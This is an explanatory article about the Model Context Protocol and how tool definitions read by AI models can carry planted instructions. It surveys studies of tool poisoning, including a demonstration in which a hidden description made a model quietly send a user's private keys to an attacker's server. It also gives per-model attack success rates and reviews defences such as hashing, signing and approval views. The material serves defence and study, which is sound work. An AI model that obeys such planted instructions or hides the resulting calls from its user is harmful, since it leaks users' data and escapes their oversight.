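# Signing, pinning and reviewing the tool definitions that AI models read

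## How tool definitions reach an AI model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a user's goal by taking actions as well as writing text. The model itself produces only text, so other programs carry out the actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or looking up an exchange rate. A tool is a function of this kind that the model can request by name. For each tool, the model reads a tool definition, a short structured text that contains the tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema of the arguments it accepts.

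The tool's supplier writes the tool definition, so anyone who connects a tool to an agent lets an outsider write part of what the model reads. Engineers manage this with practices borrowed from older kinds of software supply. A person reviews the definition, the application stores a fingerprint of it, the publisher signs it, and a changed definition needs new approval before it is used.

Most experience with these practices comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a year later one public marketplace listed more than 18,000 MCP servers. When the MCP project announced the current revision of the standard on 28 July 2026, it said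 its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds probably inflate that count, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

### Servers and clients

In MCP, a server is the program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. It may run on the user's own machine or on the supplier's computers. The client is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or code editor. It fetches the tool definitions, asks the user for approval and sends the calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation distinguishes the "host" (the whole application) from the "clients" inside it, each of which connects to exactly one server. The difference rarely matters for security, so "client" can stand for the whole application.

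For example, a small firm's bookkeeper might use an AI assistant that connects to two servers. One belongs to the firm's accounting system, which the firm trusts, and offers a tool named `read_invoices`. The other comes from a third party and offers `convert_currency(amount, from, to)`. The bookkeeper asks the assistant how much the unpaid dollar invoice from March is in euros.

### One exchange from request to answer

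The client first sends each server a `tools/list` request. Until July 2026, an opening handshake came before this request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records the removal of the handshake, and each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The server replies with its tool definitions and hints about how long the client may cache the list and who may share it. The list can change from one day to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification page also allows it to depend on the credentials in the request, so two users of the same server can receive different tools.

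Next, the client merges the definitions from all its servers into one registry and puts them in the model's context. The context is everything the model processes to produce its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, earlier tool results and the definitions. MCP covers only the exchange between client and server, so the application's developers decide which fields the model receives and when. A client with hundreds of tools may load most definitions only when a task needs them. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* compares about 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of definitions loaded at the start with about 2,000 loaded on demand.

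Instead of an ordinary answer, the model then outputs a proposed call, consisting of the name `read_invoices` and a set of arguments. The call has not run yet, so the client can still ask the user, consult a policy or refuse. The MCP maintainers recommend that a person always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them so that the user can spot malicious or accidental leaks. Both are recommendations ("SHOULD" in the specification), so a client can ignore them and still conform.

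If the call goes ahead, the client sends `tools/call` to the accounting server, which returns an invoice for 4,200 dollars. The client adds this result to the context and runs the model again. The model then proposes a call to `convert_currency` with the amount 4200, from "USD" to "EUR". The client sends that call to the third party's server, which returns the converted sum, and the model writes its answer.

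By design, the two servers never exchanged a message. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that servers should not read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. A figure from the accounting system still reached an outside company, because the model copied it from one server's result into an argument it sent to the other. The model worked out what to copy partly from text that the outside company had written.

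### The fields of a definition

The third party's definition could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "title": "Currency Converter",
  "description": "Convert an amount of money at today's exchange rate.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount to convert" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Currency code, e.g. USD" },
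      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Currency code, e.g. EUR" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

With the `additionalProperties` line, a call with any argument beyond the three listed does not fit the schema. The July 2026 revision of MCP describes seven fields, and this definition uses five of them.

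| Field | Content | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifier, which the client repeats in `tools/call` | Model and client |
| `title` | Optional display name | People |
| `description` | What the tool does and when to use it | Model, and people where the client shows it |
| `inputSchema` | The arguments, their types and usually a description of each | Model and client |
| `outputSchema` | Optional structure of the results | Client, sometimes the model |
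| `annotations` | Optional hints about the tool's behaviour | Client |
| `icons` | Optional pictures for menus and dialogs | People |

A server can also attach a `_meta` field with keys it chooses. According to *mcp_types*, the Model Context Protocol's reference for its Python types, an eighth field named `execution` was in the November 2025 revision but was removed in July 2026.

`inputSchema` has the most room for text, and it has had more since July. Earlier revisions defined only three keywords at its top level, but the current one allows the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON data. A schema can refer to another schema elsewhere on the network, although Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids software from fetching it automatically. Another keyword, `x-mcp-header`, makes a client that connects over HTTP copy an argument's value into a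 message header, where proxies and load balancers can read it. A reviewer who skims the schema can miss both the network references and the copied values.

The annotations indicate whether a tool changes anything, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call does further harm and whether the tool deals with outside parties. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers stress that all of these are hints. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. `readOnlyHint` in the example is only the third party's claim, and clients must not treat it as evidence unless they have another reason to trust the server. If a supplier omits the annotations, the client should assume by default that the tool can modify and destroy data and that it reaches the outside world. Annotations about the sensitivity of data were still draft proposals in March 2026.

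The protocol doesn't require clients to follow the intended audiences in the table. The sample program in Model Context Protocol's *Build an MCP client* gives the model only a tool's name, description and input schema. Model Context Protocol's *The Client* prints the title along with those three and calls the whole "the complete definition a host would hand to a model". Another developer might pass on the annotations as well. What a model reads about a tool therefore depends on the client, and a person may see a title and an icon that the model never receives.

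### Why a description can work as an instruction

Older software usually keeps instructions and data apart. A well-built database program, for example, sends the query and the user's input separately, and the database never executes the input, whatever it contains. A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, and every token can influence what the model generates next.

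Tool definitions also appear in a part of that sequence from which the model has learned to take direction. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's interface combines the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions into a special system prompt, the opening text in which developers normally give the model its standing orders. The definitions come first in the published template. OpenAI's *Function calling* states that definitions go into the system message, in a syntax on which the company has trained its models. The sentence "Convert an amount of money at today's exchange rate" therefore stands next to sentences that the firm's own developer wrote.

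A good description is meant to instruct the model, so a client could not solve this by removing every instruction. Both companies ask suppliers to explain when to use a tool as well as what it does. The MCP maintainers advise a server that stores temporary data to put the expiry time in the description, so that the model takes it into account. For `convert_currency`, a line such as "use this before adding up amounts in different currencies" would be sensible advice, but it would also be an outsider's instruction about how the firm should do its calculations. Whether such a line is acceptable depends on what it asks for and on whose behalf, not on whether it is phrased as an instruction.

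Training can make models more likely to disregard instructions from the wrong source, but it does not guarantee that they will. The MCP maintainers concede that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those that an attacker has planted in other content. According to Huang and colleagues, the weakness arises because the server returns the definition, the client adds it to the context without validation, and the model treats the description as a natural-language instruction. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when someone uses this path to give the model instructions that the user never asked for.

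### What a hash and a signature are

A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A client that has stored the hash of the approved `convert_currency` definition can therefore hash the definition the server sends later and compare the two values. If they match, the text is the same. A match does not show that the approved text was harmless or that the program behind the tool is unchanged, because the third party can rewrite its server without changing the definition.

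To sign a definition digitally, the publisher generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. Software computes the signature from the private key and the exact bytes of the definition, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches those bytes. A valid signature proves that someone who held the private key signed the definition. The person checking has to learn who that was by other means, because a fraudster can also produce a valid signature for his own definition. The seven fields of an MCP tool definition include neither a hash nor a signature, so clients and publishers who want them have to add them.

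### Malicious, compromised and careless suppliers

How much signing and pinning help depends on what has gone wrong at the supplier. A malicious supplier offers `convert_currency` to obtain the firm's data. It signs the definition with its own key, so the signature is genuine, and a stored hash can show only that the definition hasn't changed, not that it is safe. The firm must rely on a reviewer to notice the trap, or on controls that keep the invoices away from the converter whatever the definition contains.

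A compromised supplier is an honest company that has lost control of something it owns, such as its server or signing key, to an attacker. An attacker who controls the server but not the signing key can change the definition but cannot sign the new version, so a client that checks signatures will reject it. If the attacker has also stolen the key, the new version will pass that check. In both cases, a client that compares the definition with the stored hash will detect the change.

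An honest but careless supplier can also expose confidential data. Suppose its developers want to understand why some conversions fail, so they add an optional argument called `note` for "the purpose of the conversion" and log everything that arrives. The model, which tends to fill in the fields in a schema, may write the customer's name and the invoice number there. The supplier's logs then contain another company's confidential data, even though the tool definition has a valid signature and no deceptive text. In their study of attacks, Huang and colleagues assume an adversary who sets up or compromises a server. That assumption does not cover carelessness, and a search for hostile wording would not detect it.

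### The argument behind an approval

Suppose someone at the firm reviews `convert_currency`, finds it harmless and approves it. From then on, the firm relies on the conclusion that the assistant can keep using this tool while it works with invoices. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The reviewer saw all that the model reads. An approval view that shows the title and the description, but leaves out the descriptions of individual arguments, already breaks this premise.

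2. The definition in use is the one that the reviewer approved. The server can answer the next `tools/list` request with a different text under the same name.

3. The definition comes from the party that the reviewer meant. An MCP server reports its own name and version, the protocol verifies neither, and the maintainers tell developers not to base security decisions on them.

4. Every change that matters goes back for approval. A corrected spelling mistake hardly needs a second look, while the new `note` argument does, and someone has to draw the line between them. If the client asks about every comma, people will soon approve without reading.

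5. Data goes only where the reviewer could foresee. Someone who approves a currency converter expects it to receive amounts and currency codes. If the firm connected the accounting server a month later, the reviewer had no reason to think about invoices at all. The MCP maintainers make the general point that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guarantees none of the five. Its maintainers acknowledge in a draft of the specification that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and they leave consent and access control to application developers. In March 2026, they observed that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no further distinction.

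## Hidden instructions in tool definitions

The risk of trusting a server once it is installed became public on 1 April 2025, when two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs published an attack that relied on a tool definition alone. Their *MCP Security Notification* (2025) presents a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The code only adds the numbers, but the tool also accepts a third, free-text argument. Its description contains an instruction for the model to read certain private files on the user's machine before using the tool, pass their contents in the third argument and not mention this to the user. One file holds the configuration of the user's other servers, which often includes passwords. Another holds a private key for logging in to remote computers.

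The researchers connected the server to Cursor, a widely used AI code editor. When the user asked for a sum, the model read the files and sent their contents to the server along with the two numbers. Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but its dialog abbreviated the arguments and left out the key. A programmer who had audited the server's code beforehand would have found code that added the numbers correctly.

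### What the term covers

Invariant Labs called this tool poisoning and defined it as malicious instructions in a tool description that models can see and users cannot. This definition fits the addition tool but is too narrow for general use, because other fields can carry such instructions, a model may follow them even if the user can read them, and a reviewer who has only the text cannot establish malice. More exactly, tool poisoning means putting instructions to the model in a tool definition when the user's task does not call for them. An instruction to use three-letter currency codes is not poisoning, because a user who wants a conversion needs the call to work, even if they never mention codes.

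Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In the better-known form, the instructions arrive in a tool's results. For example, a customer could write instructions to the model in the comment line of an invoice, which `read_invoices` then returns. The customer is the attacker, while the tool's supplier is honest and its definition is clean. No one could have reviewed the comment in advance, but a client receives a tool's definition before the tool runs and can have it checked and fingerprinted.

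Attack texts do not transfer easily between tool results and tool descriptions. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) put texts written for tool results into tool descriptions. With a small Qwen model, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The transferred texts did not specify when their commands applied. The researchers think this is why they rarely worked, because a command in a description needs such a condition, while a command in a result takes effect where the model is currently reading.

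Malicious tool code is a separate problem. The currency company could record every amount that `convert_currency` receives and sell the list, even if the tool's definition is harmless. A poisoned definition, in turn, needs no harmful code because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the tool runs on the server but the exploitation happens on the client's side, in the model's reasoning. Auditing the server's code and reviewing the definition are therefore both necessary, and neither can replace the other.

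Papers do not use the term "tool poisoning" consistently. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to servers that return fabricated validation results, and lists poisoned descriptions under two other headings. Anyone comparing success rates between studies has to check what each experiment did.

### Where usage advice ends

Tool poisoning is hardest to tell apart from ordinary advice, because both contain instructions for the model. Alfred and Bob (2026) note in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* that real, harmless tools contain lines such as "use this tool proactively". In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a simple text scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, and it wrongly flagged nine. Six of those merely recommended a neighbouring tool for certain jobs.

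A tool's description can have a good reason to require a prior step. Suppose `convert_currency` accepts only the codes that the same company's `list_currencies` returns, so its description tells the model to call `list_currencies` first. The tool needs that step to work, and no additional data leaves the firm. Now suppose the description tells the model to call `convert_currency` before it sends any email. The currency company is then making rules for a tool it does not own, and all it gains from the step is access to the email. The two cases differ in whether the tool needs the step for its declared job and in what data the step moves. A scanner cannot determine either from the wording, since a supplier can always claim a need, so the judgment has to come from someone who knows what a currency converter requires.

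Self-promotion in a tool description is harder to classify. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, counts it as poisoning when a description signals that its tool is "preferred" or "more secure" than the alternatives. That seems too broad, because suppliers must be able to explain what their tools are good at. A small experiment in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) suggests that commands are the main danger. A language model chose which tools from a catalogue an agent would see. It let one attacker's tool through in all 39 tasks when the description demanded selection for every task, and in none with two softer phrasings. The experiment covered one tool in one arrangement, so the result is only an indication, but it supports a workable distinction between claims and commands. "Rates updated hourly" is a claim that a person can check. "Always choose this tool" directs the model to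 disregard the user's task, so it is tool poisoning even if the tool is excellent. A false claim to be more secure is not a command, but a reviewer should still reject it as a misdescription.

A tool definition can also steer the model through a default value, without any written instruction. Suppose a document-sharing tool has an optional argument `visibility` that defaults to `public`. If the user has not said who may read the document, a model that adopts the default publishes it. The default therefore acts as an instruction from the supplier on a question the user left open. This is sensible in a tool for posting announcements, but in a tool that handles invoices it counts as tool poisoning as much as a written instruction would, whether or not the supplier meant harm.

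Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that models respond to parts of a schema that contain no sentences. They offered five models pairs of email tools that differed only in the name of one argument. When one tool used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose it in only 1 to 10% of trials, where an even split would have been 50%. In another task, models chose tools with separate fields over tools that grouped the same fields into one object in at least 93% of trials. A reviewer who searches only for commands would miss these differences. However, none of the tools was malicious, and the study did not vary default values or measure whether data leaked.

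### Web pages as suppliers of tools

Someone at least has to decide to install an MCP server. WebMCP, which Google Chrome offers to developers in a public trial, removes that step. A web page registers tools with the browser, and an AI agent in the browser reads their definitions when it visits the page. The agent may act in a session where the user is already logged in.

On 9 June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) warned people who build such agents about two routes of attack. The first is "malicious manifests", which are tool definitions with instructions hidden in names, parameters or descriptions. The second is contaminated output from otherwise trustworthy sites. Chrome's developers consider it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself. They recommend limiting the agent to sites the task requires, scanning descriptions before any tool runs, and having a second model compare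 each proposed call with the user's request without seeing the untrusted text.

They tell agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly marks it as read-only. An attacker can abuse this advice, because on a malicious page the attacker writes both. An agent that follows it literally could skip a confirmation because the attacker labeled the tool read-only. The MCP maintainers' rule that hints from an untrusted server are not evidence is safer here.

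In a companion guide for tool developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends limiting each tool description to 500 characters and each parameter description to 150. Short descriptions are easier to review, but length is a poor indicator of whether a description is malicious. In Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, a check for descriptions over 500 characters rejected only two of 45 attack scenarios, and another check also caught both.

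An attack can also come from outside the company that owns the page, because many sites load scripts from advertisers and other third parties. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed that one such script had become malicious and added a tool to the page. The tool's description presented it as a required step before using a legitimate tool. Across four tasks, from saving an article to updating a graphics driver, GPT-5.4 called the added tool and gave it data in 78% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 38%. The agents completed the user's original task in 81% of runs, so a user who judged by the outcome would seldom have noticed the attack. The experiment used a software imitation of the browser interface, and Chrome's own version may behave differently.

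### Fields other than the description

Any text that the client passes to the model can carry an instruction, including the tool's name and title, the names, descriptions and permitted values of its arguments, and text in the output schema and annotations. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of Microsoft slides, gives an example with the instruction in the `name` field of a weather tool. Names are somewhat harder to abuse because some services check them, while descriptions have no comparable rules. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments, Amazon's model service refused a tool whose name contained a line break and a hidden comment.

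Lee and colleagues also tested fields one at a time, using a tool named `audit_logger`. With an instruction only in the description, the three models called the tool in 93% of runs on average. Setting only `readOnlyHint`, a yes-or-no field, to true led to calls in 87% of runs. Text in the argument descriptions led to calls in 33%, because Gemini called the tool every time and the other two models never did.

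The figure for the hint may partly reflect the tool's name, because the harmless comparison tool had a different one and the researchers found that an official-sounding name could attract calls by itself. When they relied on the hint in their broader test of four tasks, the rate was only 6%. Still, the experiment shows that models respond to different fields, so a review based on how one model behaves may miss what affects another.

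A tool's definition can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool. All the definitions share one context, so the model reads what each one says when it decides how to use the others. Invariant Labs also demonstrated this, with an addition tool whose description altered how the model used a trusted server's email tool. In such a case the malicious server receives no call, and the confirmation dialogs name only tools that the user trusts. A firm that looks for poisoning by checking which tools its agents have called will miss it.

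### How often models comply

Wang and colleagues built the first large benchmark, MCPTox, around poisoned tools that the model doesn't call. They took 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools, and for each test case added a poisoned tool to the definitions the model received. The model then got an ordinary request, such as creating a file. An attack succeeded if the model proposed the harmful action through one of the legitimate tools. Early accounts give 1,312 test cases. The revised paper gives 1,348, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

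Across the benchmark's 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted worked best, at 46.7%, probably because the call itself looked right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. Stronger models were often more vulnerable, and the success rate against one Qwen model rose from 23.7% to 58.5% when it reasoned before answering. These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

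*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested how much automation helps an attacker. It took 548 MCPTox cases in which the poisoned tool is never called, and had language models repeatedly rewrite the tool descriptions in response to test results. The attack success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 48.2% to 84.2%, the highest in the study, but against DeepSeek-R1 it rose only from 66.0% to 66.7%. Detectors also flagged far fewer of the rewritten descriptions, only 0.3% in one setting. The twelve model settings were again older ones, so the 84.2% is a poor guide to the models a firm would use today. The more lasting finding is that handwritten attacks can understate the danger.

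Shaikh and Montaruli made the broadest recent measurement from 22 to 24 July 2026. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and twelve frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. Each agent had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder with a planted secret. The researchers ran their own server to receive leaked data, so they could see whether any really left. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid trials, or 22.9%.

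That percentage mixes different degrees of harm. The receiving server verifiably got the secret in 255 trials, 2.8% of the total. In another 487, it got a request without the secret. In most of the remaining successes, the agent made the attacker's call to a dummy tool that could not transmit anything, so 2.8% is a minimum. The percentage also combines different kinds of attack. Twenty-six scenarios put the instruction in the description and had a success rate of 27.2%. Some of the others put it in tool results.

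The differences between models were much larger than those between frameworks.

| Model | Successful attacks / valid trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
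| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Nine of the twelve frameworks had rates between 23.4 and 26.1%. The researchers read the code of all twelve and found that none examined tool descriptions before passing them on. The study had no defended group for comparison, although its 22.9% figure is sometimes quoted as the rate "without framework defences". Pydantic AI and AG2 did better by accident, because Pydantic AI rejects a second tool with the same name and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls.

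Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, and all four declined to treat the matter as a flaw in their software. Microsoft replied that an attacker must already control the MCP server, and that its own documentation describes such servers as trusted.

The models in this study were recent, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones, and the only Google model was Gemma 3 27B, a small open model. Birhan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and six others. Descriptions designed to trigger an unnecessary call beforehand succeeded in 51.9% of trials on average, and in 40% with Opus 4.7. Descriptions designed to alter the user's arguments succeeded in 43.0% on average, never with Opus 4.7 and always with Gemini 3.1. An unnecessary call is less harmful than a stolen key, though, and the researchers tested each kind of attack only 15 times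 per model.

The same model can have very different attack success rates in different studies. DeepSeek-R1 complied in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox but in 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's trials. GPT-5.5 complied in 12.4% of Shaikh and Montaruli's trials but made the needless prior call in 80% of Birhan and colleagues' trials. The studies differ in their attack texts, surrounding software and definitions of success, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model.

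### Whether better-trained models will refuse

Some developers expect training to solve the problem, and the evidence for this is stronger than it was in 2025. In the July trials, Anthropic's newest models stayed below 2%, compared with 12 to 15% for the previous generation. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, which models almost never did in MCPTox. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tested injection attacks in general and found that one of 43 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra without any added defence. The older finding that more capable models are more vulnerable no longer holds for all models.

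Newer models are not always more resistant, though. Mistral Large 3 complied about twice as often as its predecessor. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of generations, the rate fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6, but rose slightly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. A firm that switches to a cheaper model, or whose supplier updates the one it uses, may lose protection without noticing. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

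The low rates were also measured with known attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, and they acknowledge that a model may have seen similar ones in training. Unlike Li, Wang and colleagues, who tested older models, they did not search for new wordings against each model. An attacker would search, and needs only one wording that works. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same verdict. A rate of 1.5% is therefore closer to the share of attacks that work reliably than to the chance that any given attack works on each attempt. An attacker who finds one that works can use it on every customer with the same setup.

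A model also has to see something wrong before it can refuse. It can recognise an order to send a private key to a stranger, but a plausible prior step or an unsuitable default is much harder to spot, and a model that refused all of these would also refuse many honest tools. Lee and colleagues had the hostile script replace a legitimate tool with another of the same name, so the call looked correct to the model. The attack succeeded in 94 to 100% of runs, and newer generations of models did almost no better.

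A well-trained model is worth choosing, and this made more difference in the July trials than any other choice. But a well-trained model can still be deceived. Lee and colleagues tried a defence that did not depend on the model's judgement. They restricted which arguments third-party tools could receive. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

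## What a reviewer has to see

A person who reads a poisoned definition before the model does can keep the tool out if the client displays the poisoned part, but MCP does not require the client to display it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) traces the problem to clients using separate code to turn the server's definition into a dialog for the user and into input for the model, with no rule requiring the two results to match.

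An approval view is what the client shows a person when asking them to approve a tool or a call. A faithful approval view shows the full text that the model will receive and marks anything the screen cannot display. The client should build the view from the text it is about to give the model, because it may have dropped or merged fields since the server sent them. The view should also include any field that the client acts on, even if the model never receives it.

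Some characters reach the model but are invisible on screen. Rashidi recommends that the client either show a visible placeholder for each one or refuse the definition until someone has cleaned it. Refusal is simpler for `convert_currency`, which has no use for invisible characters. A placeholder suits tools that handle writing systems that use them. If a client removes the characters only from the dialog, the reviewer approves clean text and the model still gets the original. Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, an open-source wrapper that sits between client and server, strips control characters that could alter what a terminal displays.

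Models do not always act on such text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's July trials, the attack that relied on unusual Unicode encoding failed all 209 times. Even so, a client can close the gap with little effort and need not wait until a model does act on the text.

### Reviewing the definition and reviewing each call

A client can ask a person for a decision at two points. The first is a definition review, when the user connects a server and the person decides whether a tool may enter the model's context. Later, in a call review, the person decides whether the arguments of a specific call may be sent to the server.

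Definition review can catch an instruction the job does not require, an argument the tool does not need or an unsuitable default before any data moves. It is also the only one of the two that covers a poisoned tool the model reads but never calls. However, the reviewer cannot yet know what the model will write into a free-text argument or what instructions will arrive in another tool's results.

Call review shows the actual data, so a programmer who had seen the whole third argument of Invariant Labs' addition tool would have recognised a private key. It fails when each part of the call looks right and the problem occurred in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into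 a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval views.

| What the view showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
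| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The advantage of linking the facts over listing them in order is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, volunteers with either of the two fullest views approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

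A reviewer needs to see a call's exact arguments, but for some tools they are not enough. The reviewer can learn nearly everything about a call to `convert_currency` from the arguments 4200, "USD" and "EUR", but little about a call that sends `report.csv`, because what matters is inside the file. Since someone will have to judge the calls later, whoever reviews the tool definitions has a reason to prefer tools with few, short and readable arguments.

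### Where approval views fall short

The simplest defect is truncation. When Huang and colleagues tested seven clients in November 2025, Claude Desktop and Cline, a code editor extension, displayed every argument, but long values ran past the edge of the dialog and the user had to scroll sideways to read them. Cline and Anthropic's command-line client showed tool descriptions on a setup page, where they were hard to find by the time of a call, so the user could see what the model was sending but not the text that had led the model to send it. A client can fix these problems by wrapping long values, stating their length and linking each call to the approved definition.

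Text inside the input schema is easier to miss. Arguments can be nested, each with its own description, and a dialog that prints only the tool's main description shows none of these. One of Rashidi's test tools used an argument's description to request the whole conversation, including any credentials in it. Another had a default value that switched off a test runner's safeguards. Both got past a keyword filter, but they were ordinary text that anyone reading the full schema could have noticed.

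A list of permitted values, which JSON Schema calls an enum, deserves the same attention as a default. Suppose `convert_currency` had an argument named `source` with the permitted values "invoice", "salary" and "contract". Every call would then reveal to the currency company what kind of document the amount came from, even though the list looks harmless. The reviewer has to see the values as well as the argument's name to notice this.

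A schema may also refer to a document at another address. *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1's personal learning project on detecting changed tool definitions, includes a case in which someone edits that outside document. The edit changes which arguments the tool accepts without changing any byte of its definition. If the approval view shows only the address, the reviewer cannot see what they are accepting. The client should mark the reference as unresolved and refuse the tool, or the supplier can put the missing schema in the definition.

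Some fields never appear in a typical dialog. jkelly-dev1 lists the annotations, the icons, the output schema and the `x-mcp-header` keyword. A supplier who adds that keyword to an argument that holds an access token exposes the token to proxies along the route, while a dialog that shows only the name and description looks the same as before. A stored hash can cover a field that no dialog shows, but a person still needs to see the field to judge it.

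Instructions can also be split across several tools (*ShareLock*, Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), so a reviewer has to read their definitions together.

### Which fields reach the model

The model supplier's interface limits which fields a client can pass on. jkelly-dev1 found that Anthropic's interface accepts only a tool's name, description and input schema, and returns an error for a title or an annotation. OpenAI's accepted an unknown field but did not indicate whether the model had received it. A client developer who wants the model to know a tool's title may therefore merge it into the description. Because clients can differ in what they pass on, two clients connected to the same server can need different approval views.

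jkelly-dev1 tested whether the fields that reviewers rarely see affect a model's behaviour by making five changes to a definition. For each change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each did the same task six times with the original definition and six times with the altered one, for a total of 120 calls.

Most of the changes had no measurable effect. Neither a misleading title nor an instruction planted in an unknown field led either model to the wrong tool. Marking an argument for copying into a header did not change the calls, apart from one stray result per model. When a tool that posts replies was labelled read-only, GPT-5.6 Terra used it six times out of six, the same as without the label. Claude Opus 5 looked up the ticket first and never reached the decision that the test was meant to measure.

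The fifth change widened the input schema by adding an optional argument for a callback address, with an outside address as the default, and by allowing arguments that the schema did not name. Claude Opus 5 refused all six times, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool all six times. A short follow-up traced the refusals to the new argument and its default. GPT-5.6 Terra did not fill in the callback address, so these six calls do not show a leak to that address, but it sent a ticket number that the original schema would have excluded.

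jkelly-dev1 concludes from these results that the unseen fields mainly deceive the person in charge and seldom steer the model. That is plausible, but the test is too small to settle it. If a change swayed a model one time in four, six trials would still show no effect about 18% of the time. The read-only test also could not have shown an increase, because GPT-5.6 Terra already used the tool every time. Lee and colleagues used a different task and found that the read-only label did attract calls.

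Reviewers need to see these fields in any case, because clients act on them. VS Code, for example, skips its confirmation for tools marked read-only. The split over the widened schema matters more when a firm chooses its controls, because a reviewer who sees the new argument can reject it whichever model the firm uses.

### What scanners can add

A scanner checks definitions automatically, usually before the client gives them to the model. Keyword scanners search for suspicious patterns, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to read a file of passwords. Model-based scanners use a language model or a trained classifier to assess the definition. Both kinds can check thousands of definitions, so they are useful for deciding what a person should look at first.

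Shaikh and Montaruli's keyword scanner rejected only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and raised false alarms on 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Some of the 25 attacks it missed had their instructions outside the description. Others had instructions phrased as company policy or written in another language. At these rates, a firm that scanned 1,000 tools, ten of them poisoned, would get about 75 alarms, only about four of them for poisoned tools.

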